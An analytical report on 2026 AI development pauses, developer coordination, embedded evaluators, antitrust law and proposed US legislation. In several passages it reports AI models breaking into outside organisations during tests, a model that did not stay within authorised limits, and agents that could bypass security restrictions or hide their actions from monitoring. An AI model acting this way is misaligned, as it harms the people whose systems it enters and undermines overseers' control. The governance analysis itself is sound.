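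OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in the same weeks. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) adds that Sam Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead with a stock market listing amid the growing safety risks. Shelving Astra was the year's clearest case of a developer refusing to sell a model because of its test results. OpenAI may also have given up a chance to retake the lead that autumn. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model on offer and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI's version 6.2.

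Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. On 30 July the company disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It paused the higher-risk environments in which its models practise tasks, and suspended some cyber tests. While tests are suspended, the developer learns less about what its models can do.

Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Set criteria are better than letting managers decide when people have done enough, although Anthropic wrote them itself. Axios summed up both companies' measures by noting that "neither is stopping".

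Anthropic and Google kept releasing models after Amodei's first call for a slower pace and the incident that led OpenAI to stop. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei published his call and two days after the incident. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

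### How much the six-week delay amounts to

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, and says that no incident forced the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of 30 November. Anthropic had decided that the models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, and Amodei said it would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

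Anthropic says it has used the time to set up isolated computing clusters that make its model weights harder to steal, and that it is improving the data and training environments that shape its models' behaviour. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the second group is around 2% of the company, though probably a much larger share of its researchers. By comparison, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

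Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the delay on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a sham. That reply is a good answer if Anthropic lied outright, but a weaker one if the November date was merely optimistic, because companies often miss their own deadlines and no employee would see a scandal in that.

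Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real. The company filed it on 26 October, before the original start date, and wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. The blog Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk, and thinks something was delayed. It objects that Anthropic presented the delay as a business risk in the prospectus, then as an example of responsible leadership five weeks later, after its shares had started trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company warned in the prospectus that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

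But these descriptions are compatible, and a precaution that required no sacrifice would deserve less credit. They also complicate Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, since it did so with one part of its work for a limited time.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what the delay cost the company. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But the delay had been public since October, and Tech Trenches notes that a big index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

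The delay is also only partial, because smaller-scale research continues. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports a footnote in which Amodei says this will win back some of the lost time, though far from all of it. The effective delay is therefore shorter than six weeks, but outsiders can't estimate by how much. Anthropic must also pay for most of its computing contracts, worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity, so it has a strong reason to put the idle chips to other work.

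Amodei argues that six weeks is "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Those figures support him, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic may have lost little ground to OpenAI, which another commenter on the LessWrong post estimates was slowed about as much that autumn by its own safety problems. But it seems to have lost the full six weeks to Google, which kept releasing models.

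Six weeks is a short pause given how fast development is moving. METR, which had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the speed has doubled, a year with a complete six-week stop would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old speed. A few weeks may be enough to secure a computing cluster, but they are unlikely to be enough to produce a plan for aligning superintelligence, which Hubinger said nobody has.

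Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Withholding Mythos from general release from February to June was probably a larger sacrifice of this kind than the six weeks, because Anthropic already had the model and could have sold it.

### The 14-day wait and the hold on releases

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody at the company may use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but staff may use it for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. This gives people some time to study a new model before anyone uses it to build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that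 Amodei regards the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A two-week wait costs less than two weeks of progress, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose a new model lets them work *k* times as fast as the old one. The wait then sets their research back by

14 × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

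If the new model makes research 20% faster, Anthropic loses a little over two days. If it doubles the speed, the loss is seven days, and if it makes research ten times as fast, nearly 13. The rule therefore slows Anthropic only slightly now, but it would have a larger effect as models did more of the work of building their successors. It would matter most if a new generation took only a few weeks to build, since two weeks would then be a large part of the cycle.

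The exemption for safety work makes sense, because a new model may be the best available tool for finding flaws in itself. But it also creates a loophole, because training methods that make a model more reliable can also make it more capable, and the company has to decide case by case whether a project counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches points out that he does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model. The blog criticizes this by quoting his own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

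The hold on general releases is separate from the six-week delay, though some press reports conflated the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. That limit addresses a weakness of most restricted releases, which do not limit internal use.

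The release hold probably affects Anthropic's revenue sooner than the pretraining delay does. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report the company's statement that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore revenue. The loss depends on how long the hold lasts, and Anthropic has set no date for ending it. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei described the hold, so it already had recent products to sell.

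### Who decided when to resume

OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's release hold followed poor results in the companies' own tests. Only the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait were purely precautionary, and even those came after several companies' models had broken into other people's systems that summer. A developer that has seen such incidents already has enough evidence to know that its controls may be weak.

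When an incident causes a pause, the company can resume once it has found and repaired the fault, as OpenAI did on 1 October. It can do so without asking whether it should be building the system at all. A precautionary delay has no such endpoint, so someone has to decide how much safety is enough. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides what "satisfied" means.

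In every case, the company decided whether to resume or keep waiting. METR and Redwood could report weaknesses at OpenAI but could not keep training paused until they had checked the repairs. Embedded evaluators might be able to confirm the dates of a delay and whether staff observe the 14 days, but they too could only report what they found.

None of these decisions led a rival to announce a matching delay. Johnson thinks Anthropic meant its pause to nudge other frontier companies to call for a larger halt. OpenAI published a statement the same day saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asking every frontier developer to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement included no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

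The pauses also changed when and how securely the companies built their models much more than what they built. OpenAI removed internet access during training, and Anthropic is improving its training data, but both still plan to build more capable agents. Every completed or scheduled pause was short enough that a company a few months ahead of its competitors could take it without falling behind. The 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were ready, however long that took. Nothing either company did in 2026 shows how it would act if the necessary safety work took longer than its lead.

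## Agreements among developers, verification and competition law

A developer that can pause only until its rivals catch up could pause for longer if they paused too. In 2026 the heads of the largest American developers said publicly that they wanted something of this kind. To arrange it among themselves, they would have to exchange promises and check that everyone keeps them. They would also have to comply with competition law, under which agreements among rivals to do less are suspect.

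### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back only if rivals do the same or some other stated condition is met. It suits a stag hunt, because a developer that makes one cannot end up holding back alone. But if four developers each promise to slow down once the other three have, all four can continue at full speed indefinitely without breaking their promises, because none of them has to slow down first.

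One remedy is an agreement that binds all its signatories at once, after enough developers have signed. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 parties, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of CFCs, had ratified it. If each of four developers has an independent 90% chance of signing, all four will sign 66% of the time, and at least three will sign 95% of the time. Requiring only three signatures makes an agreement much more likely but leaves a fourth developer that doesn't sign free to race, and that developer is probably the one least worried about the danger.

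An agreement can also fail because developers wrongly suspect each other of cheating. Suppose any of the four developers may leave as soon as it thinks another has cheated, and each developer has a 5% chance each month of being wrongly judged a cheater by the others. Even if everyone complies, the agreement has only a 29% chance of lasting six months. If better checks cut each developer's monthly chance of being misjudged to 0.5%, the agreement's chance of lasting six months rises to 89%.

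OpenAI made a different sort of conditional promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. This avoids the problem of every developer waiting for the others, because the one that is behind gives way.

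However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and companies rarely conclude that a competitor is both ahead of them and more deserving. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so these two companies would probably disagree about which should give way. The clause also does not apply if the leading project is careless.

### What the companies and their staff have signed

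On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they went to the government because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

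Besides Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, the signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer and Meta's chief scientist. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reprints a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their respective staffs by LinkedIn's figures. He found xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither promised to do anything different as a result.

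Nate Soares complained that the letter was too soft. If experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, somebody would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the cautious wording allowed people to sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to slow down. That is probably why so many senior people signed, but it also makes it hard to tell from their signatures when they would support a slowdown.

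Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and called for a slower pace now. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

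Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would give evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which can happen without a public release. None of the four men named a speed, a starting date or a way to measure progress, so it is hard to see how any of them could break the agreement.

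Seventeen days later, the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
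2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the four layers concern how a company supervises its models, and none limits how fast it develops new ones. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not specify a testing method.

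At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They agreed only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to CNA (2026).

None of these commitments legally requires a company to slow down. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements. No rival could force a signatory to keep its promises, though a company that falsely claimed to have complied might face legal trouble for misleading investors or customers, and an evaluator may have rights under its contract.

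### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators' access has varied a good deal. The table compares a pilot at OpenAI with two later arrangements, using details from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

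| | OpenAI pilot, July to August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | One from METR and one from Redwood | Six | Six, for four months |
| **Access** | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
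| **Publication** | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | METR's own findings, with no veto but narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| **Can evaluators discuss redactions?** | No | Yes, METR can dispute them in public | Yes, Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

During the pilot, METR and Redwood found a way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all their users' permissions, in addition to the weakness that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the faults, but the public saw only the summary.

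METR's main published result from its work with Anthropic so far is a November estimate of how fast the company's models are improving, which Anthropic heavily redacted. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with narrower access, is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, Transluce and Goodfire also have agreements with OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the access falls short of what Altman promised in September.

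These evaluators report to the company and, within limits, to the public. This helps to find faults, but a conditional commitment depends on someone telling rivals promptly whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace. A public report comes out only after the evaluation, the writing and any argument over redactions are finished. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay makes a shared slower pace hard to sustain.

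Some promises are also much easier to check than others. If evaluators have time to examine a random tenth of a company's projects, they have a 10% chance of finding a breach confined to one project and about an 88% chance of finding one that involves 20. A very large training run would therefore be hard to hide, since it occupies many people and chips. Anthropic's 14-day ban on using a new model for capabilities research would be harder to check, because one small team could break it.

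METR also cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models. A more efficient architecture can speed up progress without extra chips, and METR could measure the resulting model but might not learn where the improvement came from. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people could keep up with the paperwork. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established practice.

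Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, who would then lose one of their best ways of learning what to investigate. Under the November terms, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

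### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A subscriber who wanted to use it against a joint slowdown would have to establish several things:

1. Separate companies made an agreement. A developer that decides to slow down alone has agreed with nobody, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.
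2. The agreement restrained competition. Developers compete on how good their models are and how soon they arrive, so a pact to slow down limits competition much as a pact to produce less steel would.
3. The restraint was unreasonable. Courts condemn plain agreements to fix prices or limit output automatically. They judge many other agreements, including some safety standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.
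4. The subscriber lost something as a result. A plaintiff who proves this can collect three times the damages.

A safety motive may not do much to protect an agreement among developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument with far more lives at stake. A court might try hard to distinguish their case, but no company could count on that.

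Even offering a conditional commitment carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive said on a public call with investors that it would end a price war if its only rival did too. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A developer's offer to slow down if its rivals do has the same form, although a regulator may well see a safety measure differently from a price rise.

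Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies mostly reached their agreement on 12 September, after preparing for it with the July letter, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By 19 September, the companies had not commented, and no court had considered the claims or allowed the four to represent other subscribers.

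The plaintiffs' first step, proving that the companies made an agreement, looks like the hardest. Altman, Musk and Hassabis answered Amodei in public, but vaguely, and Anthropic and Google soon released new models. The companies can argue with good reason that they agreed on nothing definite, though this would disappoint anyone who hoped they had. A more precise agreement would be easier for rivals to rely on, but also easier for a plaintiff to prove.

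Amodei foresaw the competition law problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before starting to build confidence. He is right about embedded evaluators, because each company can admit them on its own, but that does not make an agreement to limit the pace of development legal.

The former Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin suggested another route, a presidential working group like the one on financial markets, which they say has brought competitors together without antitrust concerns (*‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column in the Irish Times). Such a group could help companies share evidence and advise the government. It would be less useful for agreeing on an actual limit, because officials who promise not to prosecute cannot stop subscribers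 from suing.

A firm exemption would therefore need a statute. The Defense Production Act is a precedent. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment under the agency's supervision, with a legal defence against antitrust claims. But Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

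### The suspicion of a cartel

Hawley fears that the companies would use an exemption to collude and stifle competition. The Financial Times column says it is reasonable to suspect a "cosy cartel" with captured regulators, or simply a wish to slow a ruinously expensive race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, so the leading company has the most to gain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a similar complaint, calling the proposed agreement a club with "membership rules" written before the guest list.

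The objection has some historical support. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share their pollution-control technology, which seemed to serve the public. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that met to set safety standards could likewise choose the standards that cost them least, or ones that only large companies could afford to meet.

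The plaintiffs in California go further and argue that responsibility comes from a competitive market. That is doubtful for AI because, as Askell and colleagues point out, customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is. Competition law is also poorly suited to the problem, because it protects subscribers who would like a better model sooner, while most of the people a slower pace would make safer are not in the market.

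So the objection is a strong reason not to let developers write the terms of a slowdown in private, but a much weaker reason to oppose a slowdown. An agreement would look less like a cartel if it covered only dangerous capabilities and not prices, new companies could join on the same terms, and someone who owned no shares in the companies involved set the limits. If companies resisted these conditions, their resistance would support Karpf's suspicion more than any remark about Anthropic's share sale.

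### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary, self-funding arrangement for developers. It builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a powerful AI has a 50% chance of working and is worth 20 if it does. The first company to deploy gets 80% of the value and the second gets 20%. Each company loses 20 in a disaster, and deploying first reduces a company's payoff by 3.

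Being first: 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 20 − 3 = −5

Being second: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 20 = −8

Both companies expect a loss, but each would still rather be first than second because the disaster hurts them equally. With these numbers, they would race at a loss for any AI worth between 10 and 32.5, a range Tan calls the "Suicide Region". The range shrinks as AI becomes safer, and in this example it disappears once the chance of success reaches 95%.

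Kapelko's mechanism tries to close the range by making safety research advance faster:

1. A matchmaker finds two developers that would both gain from sharing computing power, data or research findings that don't undercut either of them.
2. It charges them a fee equal to the extra expected harm from the speed-up that their cooperation causes. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.
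3. It spends the fee on alignment research.
4. If two developers later cooperate behind its back to avoid the fee, it excludes them from future matches.

Suppose a match is worth $100 million to each company and each pays a $20 million fee. Cheating saves $20 million once but risks losing $80 million on every later match. If there is one match per period, cheating pays only when a company thinks the chance of each further match is below 20%. The threat should therefore deter cheating for most of the race, but it would weaken near the end, when a company expects to win before the next match.

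Setting the fee is harder than this suggests. If a match raised the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the correct fee would be $100 billion. Few companies would pay that, so there would be no match and no money for research. A fee low enough to attract them would not cover the harm, and the matchmaker would be subsidising the race. Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperation comfortably exceed any reasonable fee, but does not estimate the gains or the fee for real companies.

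Kapelko's main worry is that safety research also makes models more capable. If too large a share of the money "leaks" in this way, no number of matches is enough to make safety win. The limit is *A* / (*A* + *B*), where *A* grows with how much safety the money buys and how far off deployment is, and *B* grows with how much the leaked money speeds up AI and how much safety work remains. If *B* is three times *A*, the mechanism fails once a quarter of the money leaks. In a stricter version of the model, if any money leaks, a very large number of matches makes things worse. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results have little correlation with general capability, but admits that there is no agreed way to apply this test to some research, including the study of what happens inside models.

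The mechanism also has to start well before anyone is close to deploying a dangerous system, and it does not protect against a sudden jump in capability. The body running it would arrange for rivals to pool their data and discoveries and would shut out those that dealt with each other directly, so it would probably need its own exemption from competition law.

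## Whether law must do what developers cannot

Kapelko's matchmaker could expel a developer that cheated, but it could not make anyone join. A law can bind developers that never agreed to it. That is the main attraction of external constraint, meaning limits on developers that others can enforce, and the argument for it starts from the weaknesses of voluntary restraint:

1. A developer that holds back alone pays for it, and so far each has done so only briefly.
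2. An agreement among developers is unstable, because each may gain by leaving it, and in the United States it may also be illegal.
3. Outsiders can't tell from what companies publish whether they are keeping their promises.
4. A law could bind every developer that matters, and officials could check compliance and punish breaches.
5. So if AI development needs more restraint than it has now, a law must impose it.

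Most critics of regulation reject step 4. Even if voluntary restraint fails, legislators may write a bad law, or a good law may not apply to developers in other countries.

Newport rejects step 1 for long-running agents, which he thinks companies could drop and lose almost nothing. Step 2 is qualified by a result in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms that see a high enough danger can keep to a shared pace without a law. But firms in those models that see only a modest danger to their profits all prefer to race, so no agreement among them can protect everyone else. That may be the best argument for a law.

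Others doubt that AI needs more restraint at all. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) cites OpenAI's decision in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, to withhold the full version of its GPT-2 model over fears of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive and did no great damage. One false alarm about a weak model is a poor guide to models that have already broken into other organisations' systems. But it is a good reason for a law to rely on evidence that someone other than the developer has checked.

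Some leaders of AI companies accept much of the argument. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that AI laboratories alone cannot address the risks, according to Outlook Business's *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*.

### The proposals of 30 November

On the day he announced Anthropic's pretraining delay, Amodei also outlined a federal law based on five principles. Lifland (2026) quotes most of them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes the rest.

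1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they sell it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use.
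3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would have a narrow exemption.
5. The law would slow development itself. It could cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers capability levels, which an agency would set.

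Amodei had asked for less in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing and government power to block unsafe models from deployment. He wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon. By November he wanted a speed limit and government power over models that companies never release.

As with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, the cost of the longer one depends on how much faster the new model makes research.

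| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 54 days | 81 days |

These losses recur with every generation. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, he would expect delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. In his model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. All these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

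The word "significantly" could weaken the waiting period. Ten successive improvements of 5% each would make a model 63% better, and a company could argue that none of them was significant. To prevent this, an agency would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about principle 5, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but they would have to judge whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities, because the present science of risk assessment can't settle that question. But a cap restricts harmless and dangerous research alike, and a company that doubles the efficiency of its methods can do twice as much research with the same computing power.

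OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. They call for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, arguing that people might be unable to control an AI they could not begin to understand, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

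OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, so a lower figure means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures OpenAI published on 22 November. The last column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the next token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

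| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

A few percentage points separate an early chatbot from a model that can do original mathematics, so a legal limit on perplexity would have to be very precise. But developers test on different data, and OpenAI tests on its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to check its figures, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. Pachocki admits that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more dangerous. OpenAI proposes using other tests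 alongside perplexity, and the law would probably have to rely heavily on them.

OpenAI's statement does not name a law, enforcer or penalty. Altman called it a "high-level idea" and said the details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company had been a little more specific in September, when it said state laws and a federal framework could help, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

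OpenAI's idea is in one respect more radical than Amodei's, because a limit on superintelligence could require companies to stop, while his waiting period only determines how fast they may go. OpenAI's founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued against stopping in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023. They wrote that it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Any limit strict enough to matter would face the same problem if some developers refused to accept it.

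Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and outlaw superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar replied to Amodei that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

### What existing law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers concern models on the European market, so they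 probably give the Commission little power over a model that an American company uses only internally to build its next model.

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large frontier developers publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, meant to gather evidence for stricter rules later.

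Disclosure can make it easier to catch a company breaking a promise, but it doesn't make the promise binding. The penalties are also small. A fine deters a company only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach.

Suppose a company could earn $500 million by skipping a required wait, and inspectors have a 25% chance of noticing. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make skipping the wait unprofitable on average. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, still too little. An order to withdraw a model could cost the company far more than either fine, so the power to block a model matters more than the size of the penalty.

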